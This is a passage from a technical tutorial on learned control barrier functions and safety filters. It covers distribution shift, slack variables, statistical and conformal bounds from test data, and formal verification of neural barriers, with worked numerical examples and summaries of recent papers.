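Like a safety filter, any policy that differs from the recorded behaviour may take the system to states missing from the recordings. This is a distribution shift even if the vehicle, obstacle and physics stay the same.

Suppose every recording began with the example car 1.2 units from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it. By the time the car reached the obstacle, its sideways displacement from random steering would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 units. A filtered car has to pass at least 0.2 units to the side, or 3.5 standard deviations, so the training data would contain almost no examples of the states that the filter creates.

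Uniform starting states largely prevent this for the example car, because its state is only position and heading, and the starts cover both. The filtered car then visits states covered by the data, but in a different order, and spends more of its time near the boundary, where data is scarce. A robot with many joints lacks this protection because no practical number of starts covers all its states.

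### A robot arm among random obstacles

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) tests a learned barrier on a simulated seven-joint arm. A neural network compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, called a latent state. A planner changes this state in small steps until the hand reaches a target, and the network converts each new state back into an arm position.

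The barrier was trained with sign losses on safe and colliding positions and a discrete-time barrier condition on transitions from a planner that ignored obstacles. At deployment, if a proposed step violates the condition, the system moves the latent state along the barrier's gradient just far enough that the condition should hold again, up to a maximum correction size.

A plan succeeded if the hand ended within 10 mm of the target and an exact geometric check found no collision. The table shows the best result for each setting and the decay rate γ that produced it. For comparison, it includes an earlier type of planner that uses a collision classifier instead of a barrier.

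| Obstacles | Method | Success | Reached target | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | Barrier, γ = 0.20 | 75.6% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| One, fixed | Classifier | 63.6% | 79.4% | 68.2% |
| Four possible positions | Barrier, γ = 0.10 | 83.8% | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Random | Barrier, γ = 0.05 | 33.0% | 69.4% | 39.8% |
| Random | Classifier | 70.5% | 79.2% | 79.8% |

The barrier did better than the classifier with a fixed obstacle but much worse with random ones. Ravula and Ramesh give two reasons for the worse result. The barrier's input grew to 11 numbers, and 15,000 training scenarios were too few for an input that size. The corrected planner also visited states that differed from those in the training transitions, in which nothing avoided the obstacle.

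The second reason cannot explain the drop alone, because the barriers in the two restricted settings also learned from a planner that ignored obstacles, and they worked far better. Perhaps those barriers could still generalise to the new states because the obstacle varied so little. Retraining the barrier on the corrected planner's transitions would have helped to separate the two causes, but Ravula and Ramesh did not do this.

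The results for other decay rates show that the barrier was not a certificate even in the simplest setting. With γ = 0, the condition does not allow the barrier value to fall, yet 11.8% of plans with the fixed obstacle collided. Either the barrier was wrong at some states or the correction did not restore the condition. With γ = 1, which corresponds to FISOR's rule, 99.0% of plans reached the target but only 58.4% avoided a collision.

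### What the barrier condition requires below zero

With random obstacles, the average barrier value before correction was −0.28. At a state with that value, the discrete-time condition h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) with γ = 0.05 only requires h to rise by 0.014 in the next step. The system could satisfy the condition at every step and still take 14 steps to bring h halfway to zero, and h might never reach zero.

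A small γ is therefore strict inside the safe set and lenient outside it. With γ = 1, the reverse is true, and a system with a negative value must return to the safe set in one step. The theory does not require the same rate on both sides, so engineers could use a small γ for positive values and a larger one for negative values.

The average may also combine very different barrier values. Training pushed the barrier above 1 at safe states and below −1 at unsafe ones. An average of −0.28 could mean that most states had slightly negative values, or that 64% had a value of −1 and 36% had a value of 1.

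A stricter condition helps only if some control can satisfy it. When the example car is 0.4 from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it, the left-turn barrier is −0.079, so with α(h) = h the barrier must rise by at least 0.079 per second. A full left turn only holds it constant, and every other steering rate makes it fall, so the filter's quadratic program has no solution.

### Slack variables

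Software on a real vehicle has to output some control even when the program is infeasible. A common solution is to add a slack variable s, which measures how far the control may violate the condition:

minimise (u − u_ref)² + ps, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) − s and s ≥ 0, with u in U.

This program always has a solution, because s can be as large as necessary. But the hard constraint has become a penalty with weight p, so the filter may now violate the barrier condition even where it could have satisfied it.

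For the example car, suppose p = 3 and the reference command is to drive straight. At 0.8 from the obstacle's centre, the filter outputs the required steering rate of 0.58, with s at zero. At 0.53, where only a full turn is safe, it outputs 0.60, which violates the constraint. It would output the full turn only if p were at least 5. In general, the weight needed to avoid a violation depends on the state and grows without limit as the control's immediate effect on h shrinks.

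Many implementations penalise the squared slack s² instead of s, so the filter uses some slack whenever the constraint changes the command, however large the weight. At 0.8, a weight of 10 gives a steering rate of 0.41 instead of 0.58.

The filter can avoid this trade-off by solving two problems in order. It first finds the smallest possible s, then chooses the control nearest to the reference command among those that achieve that s. It satisfies the condition exactly wherever possible, and at 0.4 it chooses the full turn. FISOR and Safe Flow Q-Learning have similar priorities, since they ignore reward at infeasible states. The invariance theorem does not apply at a state where s is positive, whichever of these rules is used.

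### Retraining on the filtered system's data

The most direct remedy for the shift is to keep retraining the barrier on states the filtered system visits. Ravula and Ramesh propose this for their arm, citing DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation learning method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011.

DAgger addresses accumulating errors. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays on the expert's path. After its first mistake, it may be in an unfamiliar state and make mistakes for the rest of the episode. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can then reach about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, that is 125 mistakes. If the clone had the same error rate on the states it visits, the expected number would be εT, or 0.5.

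DAgger runs the current policy, asks the expert for the correct control at every state it visits, adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains. The theory treats each round as a step in an online learning problem. If the learner's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, at least one of its policies must have a low loss on the states that policy visits.

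The guarantee only partly carries over to barriers. A simulator can label a state as a collision, but there is no expert to supply the correct barrier value. The theorem also bounds an average loss, and near the edge of the viability kernel a single mistake is enough to cause a crash, so even an average of half a mistake per episode would be far too many there.

Even the first round is impossible in a purely offline setting, because it requires running a half-trained filter on the real system. Simulating the new states with a learned model does not solve the problem, because the model learned from the same recordings. The arm does not have this problem, because its planner and collision checks run on a computer and can produce as many new transitions as needed.

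Some systems train a policy on a fixed dataset and then continue training it online behind a safety filter. In *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026), a filter based on a control barrier function checks each of a driving policy's actions before the vehicle carries it out, and the policy learns from the resulting transitions and corrections. This works only if a sufficiently reliable filter exists before online training begins.

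## What test episodes and held-out data prove

After choosing a policy and a filter, engineers usually run them together for many episodes and count the episodes without a violation. The percentage supports a precise statistical statement, but a much weaker one than forward invariance.

### Tests without a single failure

Suppose a controller fails in each episode with an unknown probability p, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies

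(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 500 episodes without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such episodes, or 173 days of continuous driving if each lasts five seconds. A single failure raises the number of episodes needed to about 4.7 million.

### An exact interval for a rate near 98%

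V-OCBF kept the example car safe in 98.28% of episodes, averaged over five trained networks with 500 episodes each. A single network with nine failures in 500 episodes has a rate of 98.2%. The exact 95% interval for its failure probability contains every p that satisfies both

P(9 or fewer failures) ≥ 0.025 and P(9 or more failures) ≥ 0.025.

Solving these conditions gives failure probabilities from 0.83% to 3.39%, or safety rates from 96.6% to 99.2%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 97.0% to 99.4%, which is slightly too optimistic. With no failures, the shortcut breaks down because its interval has zero width.

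The five networks together had about 43 failures in 2,500 episodes, which narrows the interval to between 97.7% and 98.8%. But that interval is for the average of the five networks, and engineers deploy only one. Tayal and colleagues report a spread of 0.54 percentage points between runs. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.58 points in tests of 500 episodes, so the results are not evidence that some networks were safer than others.

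### What the bound depends on

The 0.6% bound applies to the failure rate averaged over the test's starting states, so all the failures could come from one small region. If no group of starting states is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test, the bound rises to at most 6%.

**Episode length.** An hour contains 720 five-second stretches. If each had a 0.6% chance of failure, the car would crash about four times an hour. The real rate could be higher or lower, because after driving for a while the car is no longer in a randomly drawn starting state.

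Engineers must choose the controller before the test. Suppose they test 20 filters, each with a failure probability of 0.6% per episode. Each filter has a 5% chance of completing 500 episodes without a failure, so if the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The engineers can test the chosen filter again on new episodes, or account for the selection by using a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

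**The environment.** The test also says nothing about a car whose steering has worn out, or about a larger obstacle.

### From counting failures to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a numerical score from each test, such as the largest error a model makes during an episode, rather than just counting failures. Suppose engineers have 99 calibration scores and will obtain one more in the same way. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of landing at each of the 100 possible ranks. The probability that it is no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score is therefore at least 95%.

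For n scores and a target of 95%, the threshold is the score with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. The calculation requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model raises the threshold.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples that engineers might have drawn. With samples of 99, the true coverage varies from sample to sample around 95%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. A stronger version of the guarantee therefore adds a confidence level to account for this variation.

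Scenario optimisation chooses the best solution that satisfies a set of randomly sampled constraints, then bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. Here the barrier or safe set is already fixed, and the solution is just a threshold. Lin and Bansal (2023) prove in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* that the usual form of conformal prediction, which holds some data back from training, is a special case of scenario optimisation.

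### Checking a learned barrier step by step

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CP-NCBF*, use conformal prediction to check and improve a neural barrier. With a sample of 10,000 states and a target of 99.9%, the procedure works as follows:

1. **Calibration sample.** Draw 10,000 states independently from the whole state space.
2. **Score.** At each state, calculate the largest violation of three conditions: the two sign conditions, on states known to be safe or unsafe, and the barrier condition under the chosen controller. A positive score means that at least one condition fails.
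3. **Corrected threshold.** Sort the scores and take the one with rank 0.999 × 10,001, rounded up, which is 9,991. Without the correction from 10,000 to 10,001, the rank would be 9,990.
4. **Resulting statement.** At most nine sampled states score above the threshold. With 95% confidence in the sample, at most 0.16% of the state space does.

If the threshold is zero or lower, the three conditions hold at all the remaining states. If it is positive, the method tightens the conditions by that amount, retrains the barrier and repeats the check.

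For a Dubins car, the safe set of a barrier trained this way to the 99.9% level did not overlap the obstacle, while that of an unchecked neural barrier did. The CP-NCBF safe set was also larger than that of an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants, which needed 54 million training points compared with 20,000 for CP-NCBF. The earlier method was impractical for an aerial vehicle with six state variables and a walking robot with eight, but CP-NCBF handled both.

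CP-NCBF requires known equations of motion, which recordings alone do not provide. Its guarantee also applies to states rather than trajectories, and a small share of bad states can lie on every trajectory that ends in a collision. Suppose the earlier barrier, which is 0.2 outside the example car's obstacle, drops to −0.2 in a ring 0.003 units wide around the edge. The ring contains about 0.1% of the states outside the obstacle. The barrier condition fails at roughly half of the ring's states, where the car is heading inwards, so it holds at about 99.95% of all states outside the obstacle. Yet every car that hits the obstacle has to cross the ring, and the filter does nothing before then.

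In the CP-NCBF experiments, the measured safety rates were close to the guaranteed levels. This closeness is encouraging evidence about those barriers, but it does not follow from the theorem. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies conformal prediction to barriers learned from expert demonstrations and tests the method on point masses and unicycle models.

### Scoring whole trajectories

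Lin and Bansal avoid the gap between states and trajectories by making each test a complete run. They start with a learned safe set and a learned policy, draw N states independently from the set, and simulate the policy from each one until a fixed time limit. If k runs fail, they look for an ε that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Then, with confidence 1 − β, the system can stay safe until the time limit when started anywhere in the set except a fraction ε of it. This is again the one-sided exact binomial bound, which gives the 3/n rule when k = 0 and β = 0.05.

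Their main example has three Dubins cars that must avoid each other. Each car drives at 0.6 units per second, like the example car. Together the cars have nine state variables, which is too many for a numerical solution on a grid. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the tested set is safe.

Lin and Bansal usually set β to 10⁻¹⁶. With no failures, this replaces the 3 in 3/n with 37, so the same bound takes only about 12 times as many runs, and 3,684,118 runs without a failure would show that at least 99.999% of the set is safe. Engineers could also test 1,000 candidate sets on the same samples and choose one, because the chance that any of the bounds was wrong would be at most 10⁻¹³.

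Accepting some failures can greatly enlarge the safe set. When Lin and Bansal lowered the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, the volume of the safe set rose from 0.56 to 0.81. They also retrained networks on the outcomes of simulated runs. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, the original network yielded no safe set at the 99.99% level, while the retrained one yielded a set of volume 0.19.

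All these runs took place in a simulator with known dynamics, so the guarantee applies to the real vehicles only as far as the simulator matches them.

### Why 750,000 transitions are not 750,000 tests

The 3/n rule requires independent samples, and the transitions within a recording are not independent. The rule therefore does not justify a bound of four in a million on the rate of a kind of model error that never appeared in the 750,000 transitions from the example car's 1,500 complete recordings.

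Suppose a learned model is wrong in a small region that the car enters in one recording out of 1,000, staying for 50 steps. The region then accounts for one transition in 10,000. If the 750,000 transitions were independent, the chance that none fell in the region would be about 10⁻³³. But the transitions come from only 1,500 recordings, and the chance that none of those recordings enters the region is 22%.

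A valid calculation gives each recording one score, such as the largest model error along it. These scores are independent because the starting states and steering commands are independent across recordings. Calibration recordings must also be kept out of training, since a network may fit its training data unusually well. If engineers set aside 300 recordings, the score of a new recording will be no larger than the highest of those 300 scores with a probability of at least 300/301, or about 99.7%. Raising that probability would require more recordings, and adding steps to the existing ones would not help.

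Held-out random recordings are also poor evidence about the most dangerous error, a positive barrier value at a state from which no control can prevent a crash. A recorded crash doesn't prove that the barrier made this error, because other controls might have prevented the crash, and checking that requires a model of what they would have done. The recordings can directly show that a barrier is too cautious, because a long enough safe stretch proves that its starting state was safe.

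### Why a bound from random steering does not cover the filter

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to new trajectories recorded in the same way as the original data. Once a filter changes the steering, the new trajectories are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the bound does not apply to them.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) describes this problem for filters with a safety margin. Engineers calibrate a bound r on the model's largest error along a trajectory and tighten the barrier condition accordingly. But tightening the condition changes the filter and therefore the trajectories, and the model's error on the new trajectories can exceed r.

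They show with a simple system that the guarantee can fail. The state x must stay non-negative and starts uniformly between 0 and 1. The learned model is ẋ = u, but the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the model gets the sign of the control's effect wrong. The calibration policy always applies u = −u₀, with u₀ > 0. This makes x grow, so every calibration run is safe.

With u₀ = 1, runs of one second and a target of 90%, the calibrated error bound is about 6.2. For a barrier h = x and γ = 1, the filter requires u ≥ 6.2 − x because this pushes x up in the model, but in reality it pushes x down. If the reference control is still −1, every run leaves the safe set within 0.13 seconds. The true model error under the filter is between 12 and 16, at least twice the bound.

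A model rarely gets the direction of a control wrong, but random steering can hide smaller errors in the same way. For the version of the example car whose steering lags, an error bound calibrated on random recordings would not account for tyre slip, even though the filter's full turn would cause it.

### Coverage in the Neural Barriers experiments

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict disturbances such as wind, and uses conformal prediction to set the filter's margin. One version learns during the run, while the other trains beforehand on 40 seconds of data from a different, more cautious controller. The table shows the share of time the true disturbance lay within the predicted interval in simulation, where the target was 60%.

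| Obstacles | Disturbance | Learned during the run | Trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Towards the obstacle | 59.36% | 82.41% |
| One | Away from the obstacle | 67.29% | 76.14% |
| One | Changing over time | 63.91% | 70.05% |
| Several | Towards the centre | 56.91% | 71.15% |
| Several | Away from the centre | 58.04% | 73.91% |
| Several | Changing over time | 60.36% | 57.33% |

The experiment does not test the problem described above, although the gap between the columns resembles an effect of distribution shift. None of the data came from random controls and, more importantly, the method calibrates on recent data from the running controller. Conformal prediction requires only the calibration data, not the training data, to resemble deployment. A model trained under another controller may therefore need wider intervals, but they can still be valid. Coverage was also higher for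 the model trained beforehand in five of the six cases, whereas a harmful shift would have lowered it.

Neither version had a collision in these simulations, although the interval missed the true disturbance about a third of the time, so coverage is not a safety rate either. A miss is dangerous only if the error points towards the obstacle and the barrier condition has no margin. High coverage at each moment also does not guarantee a safe flight. If the interval covered the disturbance with a probability of 90% at each of 100 independent moments, it would cover all 100 with a probability of about 0.003%.

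Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, with a target of 90%. With their controllers, it spent between 0.38% and 1.43% of the flight time in the forbidden zone around the obstacles, compared with about 53% for two adaptive filters without conformal margins. With a robust filter it spent only 0.06% of the time there, but it kept further from the obstacles.

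### Corrections for distribution shift

Several versions of conformal prediction relax the requirement of exchangeable data, each with its own assumptions. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that are more likely in deployment. The exact weights depend on the ratio of an example's probability in deployment to its probability in the calibration data, and errors in estimating this ratio can reduce coverage. As in importance sampling, the ratio can be enormous. If a filter holds the steering between 0.9 and 1 for 72 steps, the ratio for that sequence is at least 20⁷², or about 5 × 10⁹³, because a uniform draw lands in this range one time in 20. A set of random recordings of any practical size would contain no similar sequence to weight.

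Pan and colleagues instead give recent data more weight, which requires no ratio but works well only if conditions change slowly. In their simulations, coverage was too low at first and approached the target after about ten seconds of data.

Adaptive conformal prediction raises its threshold when the interval misses the true value and lowers it when the interval contains that value. It can adapt to arbitrary distribution shifts, but according to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues it generally doesn't give a probabilistic guarantee for the controller. It also relies on misses during deployment to correct the threshold, and a single miss may mean a crash.

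Distributionally robust methods protect against every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. To choose that distance, engineers must know how far deployment will differ from the calibration data, and they cannot learn this from random recordings alone. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction for a related problem, in which other vehicles or pedestrians behave differently from those in the training data.

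Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which assumes a limit on how much any score can change. They derive this limit from how strongly the system's trajectories respond to a change in the policy. If the calibrated error bound is 0.02 and a policy update can increase the error along any trajectory by at most 0.005, a bound of 0.025 covers the updated policy with the same probability. But using the larger bound as the filter's margin changes the filter again, so they look for a margin that also covers the change it causes.

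They then run the updated policy, collect new calibration data and repeat, which preserves the probabilistic guarantee from one update to the next. With only a fixed set of random recordings, engineers would have to go from random steering to the filter in one update, and they would have to bound the error using knowledge of the car's dynamics at turn rates the recordings never reached.

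## Proving the barrier condition at every state

A certificate must hold at every state in a region, whereas tests and conformal bounds only put an upper limit on how often something goes wrong. A dataset contains finitely many states, so any proof depends on assumptions about the states in between.

### Why samples alone are not enough

Suppose a barrier candidate passes every check that the example car's recordings allow, but its safe set contains a ball of radius 0.001 that no recording entered. Suppose a second car behaves exactly like the first, except that a defect in the road throws it into the obstacle whenever it enters this ball. Both cars produce the same recordings, so any method that uses only the recordings and certifies the barrier for the first car also certifies it for the second, for which the barrier is wrong.

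More data makes the gaps smaller but never removes them. Even a sample of a billion states drawn uniformly from the box would have no state in this ball about 85% of the time. Assuming smooth dynamics does not help either, because an infinitely differentiable function can be zero outside a small ball and arbitrarily large inside it.

A useful assumption has to rule out the second car. Known equations with a few unknown parameters can do this, because changing a parameter usually changes the motion at almost every state. A Lipschitz bound is a weaker assumption that only limits how fast a function can change from one state to the next. If a function equals 0.05 at a sample and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it cannot fall below zero within 0.01 of that sample.

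### The covering proof

Robey, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), turn this observation into a proof. They assume known control-affine equations and recordings of an expert who drives safely. For each recorded state xᵢ and control uᵢ, they define

q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + α(h(x)).

This is the amount by which the barrier condition holds if the system applies the recorded control uᵢ at a nearby state x. The proof needs three facts:

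1. At every sample, q(xᵢ) is at least some positive margin m.
2. Near every sample, q changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. Every state in the region D lies within a distance ε of some sample, where ε is at most m/L.

For any state x in D and its nearby sample xᵢ, it follows that

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − Lε ≥ m − Lε ≥ 0.

At least one admissible control therefore satisfies the barrier condition at every state in D.

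The safe set must also lie inside D, so h has to be negative in a thin layer around D. The same argument proves this from samples in the layer. A computer can generate these samples, because the proof uses only the value of h there and needs no recorded controls.

The requirements can conflict, because h has to change sign over a short distance without changing too fast. In a test with two state variables, Robey and colleagues required h to be at least 0.1 at safe samples and at most −0.3 in the layer. If h changes by at most 6 per unit of distance, the drop from 0.1 to −0.3 takes a distance of at least 0.067 units. They therefore drop the 0.1 requirement for safe samples close to the layer, which makes the guaranteed part of the safe set smaller.

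They checked the theorem's conditions only in this small test. They used the length of the gradient at each sample as the Lipschitz constant near that sample. The function could be steeper a short distance away, so the check is not quite a proof. For a harder problem, with two aircraft and six state variables between them, they report only simulations.

### How many samples the example car needs

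The left-turn barrier has no margin on part of its boundary, so this method cannot prove it at any sample spacing. If a barrier instead had a margin of 0.05 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, every state would have to lie within 0.01 of a sample, counting one radian of heading as one unit of distance. A regular grid that achieves this in the car's box has about 16 million points.

Random states are less efficient because some fall close together and leave gaps elsewhere. We can guarantee the spacing by dividing the box into 130 million small cubes with a diagonal of 0.01 and requiring a sample in each. After N uniform draws, a given cube is still empty with probability about e^(−N/M), where M is the number of cubes. The chance that at least one cube is empty is at most M times this, and about 3 billion draws bring that bound down to 1%. Fewer would probably be enough, since requiring a sample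 in every cube is stricter than necessary.

The car's dataset has at most 750,000 transitions. Even if the samples were spread out perfectly, only an eighth of the box would be within 0.01 of one. Successive positions are actually 0.006 units apart, so their neighbourhoods overlap heavily and cover only about 2% of the box.

A sample also helps only if its control is suitable. Where the car must steer at 0.9 or harder, only one uniform draw in 20 is suitable, so random recordings would need about 20 times as many samples there. Robey and colleagues advise that experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, which random steering rarely does. If the equations are known, however, engineers can calculate a suitable control at each grid point, and the proof then requires 16 million evaluations of the barrier and no recordings.

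This works for three state variables but not for many more. At the same spacing, a box with sides of length 2 needs the following numbers of grid points:

| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Robey and colleagues point out that expert recordings can reduce the number of samples needed by concentrating on the states that matter for a task. The certificate then covers only those states.

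### Building a barrier with a scenario program

The covering proof checks a barrier that already exists. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, construct one from samples, for systems with unknown equations and random noise. Their barrier B is a polynomial that is low at safe states and high at dangerous ones. It is at most 1 at the starting states and at least λ in the failure set, and its expected value rises by at most c per time step. The system then fails within H steps with probability at most

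(1 + cH)/λ.

With c = 0.5, H = 10 and λ = 60, for example, this is 10%.

The method draws states at random, observes where the system goes next from each, and searches for coefficients that satisfy these conditions at the samples by the largest possible margin. This search is a convex program, which computers can solve reliably. Let K be the smallest margin at any sample.

A polynomial with few coefficients is unlikely to satisfy the conditions with margin K at millions of random samples by chance, so with high confidence only a tiny share of all states has a margin below K. If the conditions failed at some state, every state within a distance K/L of it would also have a margin below K, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If this ball takes up more than that tiny share, the conditions hold everywhere with the same confidence.

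For a polynomial with ten coefficients in the example car's box, with L = 5 and K = 0.05, this argument requires about 1.2 billion random states at 99% confidence, even without noise. A shorter paper by the same group, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), gives an explicit formula for the sample count. The count grows roughly as (L/K)ⁿ for n state variables, so with these values each additional variable multiplies it by about 100.

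In one case study, Salamati and colleagues modelled a car with a fixed steering angle that has to stay in its lane. The model has three state variables, and the car drives at 5 metres per second. They used 6 million random states and 3,000 noise samples for each, or 18 billion transitions in total. This guarantees, at 90% confidence, that the car stays in its lane for 0.3 seconds with a probability of at least 80%.

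This guarantee is weak, even though the problem is easy. The car starts at least 5.5 metres from the edge of the unsafe region and travels only about 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it is practically certain to be safe.

### Designing a controller from random controls

The same approach can design a controller k(x) from randomly drawn states and controls. For a single control, the condition on B becomes

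expected B(x⁺) + u − k(x) ≤ B(x) + c, for every x and u.

When the system follows the controller, u equals k(x) and the extra term disappears, leaving the original condition. The inequality must hold for every control, so each random control tests it, and the recordings need not contain the controller's own inputs.

Salamati and colleagues tried this on a room with one heater, which has one state variable and one control. With 1.5 million random pairs of temperature and heater setting, they obtained a controller that keeps the room comfortable for five hours with a probability of at least 80%, at 95% confidence. Averaging out the noise required 833,330 repetitions of each pair, or more than a trillion transitions in total. The proof failed when they used 100,000 pairs.

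They also tried and failed to guarantee a 90% safety probability, and write that a higher probability requires more samples. More pairs would probably not be enough. In their results with 3 million pairs, even the best polynomial violated the conditions at the samples, and adding pairs cannot improve the best fit. They would need a more flexible polynomial, or more repetitions per pair to reduce the allowance for noise.

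### Guarantees that leave out some trajectories

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, give a weaker guarantee that needs far less data. They train a neural barrier on complete trajectories from random starting states, and their theorem bounds the probability that the barrier conditions fail along a new trajectory. The bound depends on how many of the training trajectories would have been enough on their own to produce the same barrier. It is tighter when this number is small, because the barrier then depends less on the particular sample.

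They compare their method with an earlier one that covers every state. On a jet-engine model with two state variables, the results were as follows, both at 99% confidence:

| Guarantee | Data | Computing time | Trajectories that may violate the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 257,149 state pairs | 85 minutes | None |
| Most trajectories | 1,000 trajectories | 6 minutes | Up to 1.5% |

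The 99% means something different in each row. In the first row, there is a 1% chance that the sample was misleading and the barrier is wrong, but otherwise the barrier is valid at every state. In the second, up to 1.5% of trajectories may violate the conditions even if the sample was representative.

For a system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples. Their own method gave a bound with 100 trajectories, although the bound was 21%.

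They also deal with the time between recorded states, when a continuous system could briefly violate the condition. They tighten the condition by

d = t(M_f)(M_B L_f + M_f L_B),

where t is the longest time between samples. M_f and M_B are the largest sizes of the system's rate of change and the barrier's gradient, and L_f and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of these two quantities. For the example car with constant steering, M_f is at most 1.17 and L_f is 0.6. If the barrier has M_B = 1.1 and L_B = 2, steps of 0.01 seconds give d ≈ 0.035. This would use up most of a margin of 0.05.

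The theorem applies to systems without a control input, including a vehicle under a fixed controller. Applying it to the safety filter therefore requires trajectories recorded with the filter running, as is also the case for conformal bounds.

### Searching for counterexamples

If the equations of motion are known, a computer can check whole regions of states at once. One approach uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is either a state in the safe set where no admissible control satisfies the barrier condition or a failure state where h is not negative. If the solver proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate.

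The solver dReal can handle sines and exponentials, which appear in many equations of motion, to within a small numerical tolerance. When dReal rules out a counterexample, the proof is valid, but a counterexample it reports may exist only because of the tolerance. Tools such as FOSSIL alternate between training a candidate and checking it, and use each counterexample to improve the next candidate.

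SMT solvers become slow as networks grow. Bound propagation is usually faster because it replaces the exact functions with simpler upper and lower bounds. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. On an interval from a to b, x² is at least a² and −x is at least −b, so the expression is at least a² − b + 0.3. For the full interval this bound is −0.7, which is too low to prove the claim. We can halve the interval and keep halving every piece whose bound is negative. After five rounds, the interval is split into 15 pieces, all with positive bounds, so the expression is positive on the whole interval. The pieces range in width from 1/4 to 1/32, and the narrowest are near the minimum at x = 0.5.

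*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for proving the barrier condition at every state for neural barriers with control inputs. The method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each piece, it calculates linear bounds on the barrier, its gradient and the dynamics, and combines them into a lower bound on the barrier condition under the best control. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the piece along its longest edge. The method can also prove that a candidate barrier is invalid.

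Bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two benchmarks, while dReal took 11 and 30 minutes for the same networks. On two others, bound propagation took 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The 145-second proof was for a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The longest proof in the comparison took 36 minutes and examined three million pieces. The benchmarks include a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables and a limited force. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying a general-purpose network verifier to control problems.

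With three state variables and one control, the example car is small enough for such methods. But a proof for its box covers the car only until it leaves the box. If the car later turns back, it could re-enter the box at a state outside the safe set. A complete certificate must also handle states outside the box, for example with a rule for how the car may return.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

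Many neural barriers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear on each. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to prove that the safe set is forward invariant if and only if, in every polyhedron that the boundary h = 0 properly crosses, h does not decrease at the boundary as the system moves. This exact test extends Nagumo's condition to functions with kinks, where the gradient does not exist.

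The search for the relevant polyhedra starts with one state where h is positive and one where h is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches the boundary. It then moves to neighbouring polyhedra that the boundary also crosses. In each polyhedron, an optimisation program looks for a violation. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

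The table shows the smallest and largest two-layer networks that they tested on each of four systems.

| State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 + 32 | 20 seconds | Valid |
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes | Invalid |
| 3 | 32 + 32 | 80 seconds | Valid |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours | Valid |
| 4 | 8 + 8 | 8 seconds | Valid |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours | Invalid |
| 6 | 8 + 8 | 6 minutes | Valid |
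| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours | Invalid |

Of the 24 trained barriers, 7 were invalid. Verification time depends heavily on the size of the network and the number of state variables. With six variables, adding four neurons to each layer increased it from minutes to hours.

These systems have no control input, so the test applies to a vehicle only once its controller is fixed and written into the equations. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also gives region-by-region conditions for ReLU barriers in control-affine systems under a given policy.

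### Training a barrier that is easier to prove

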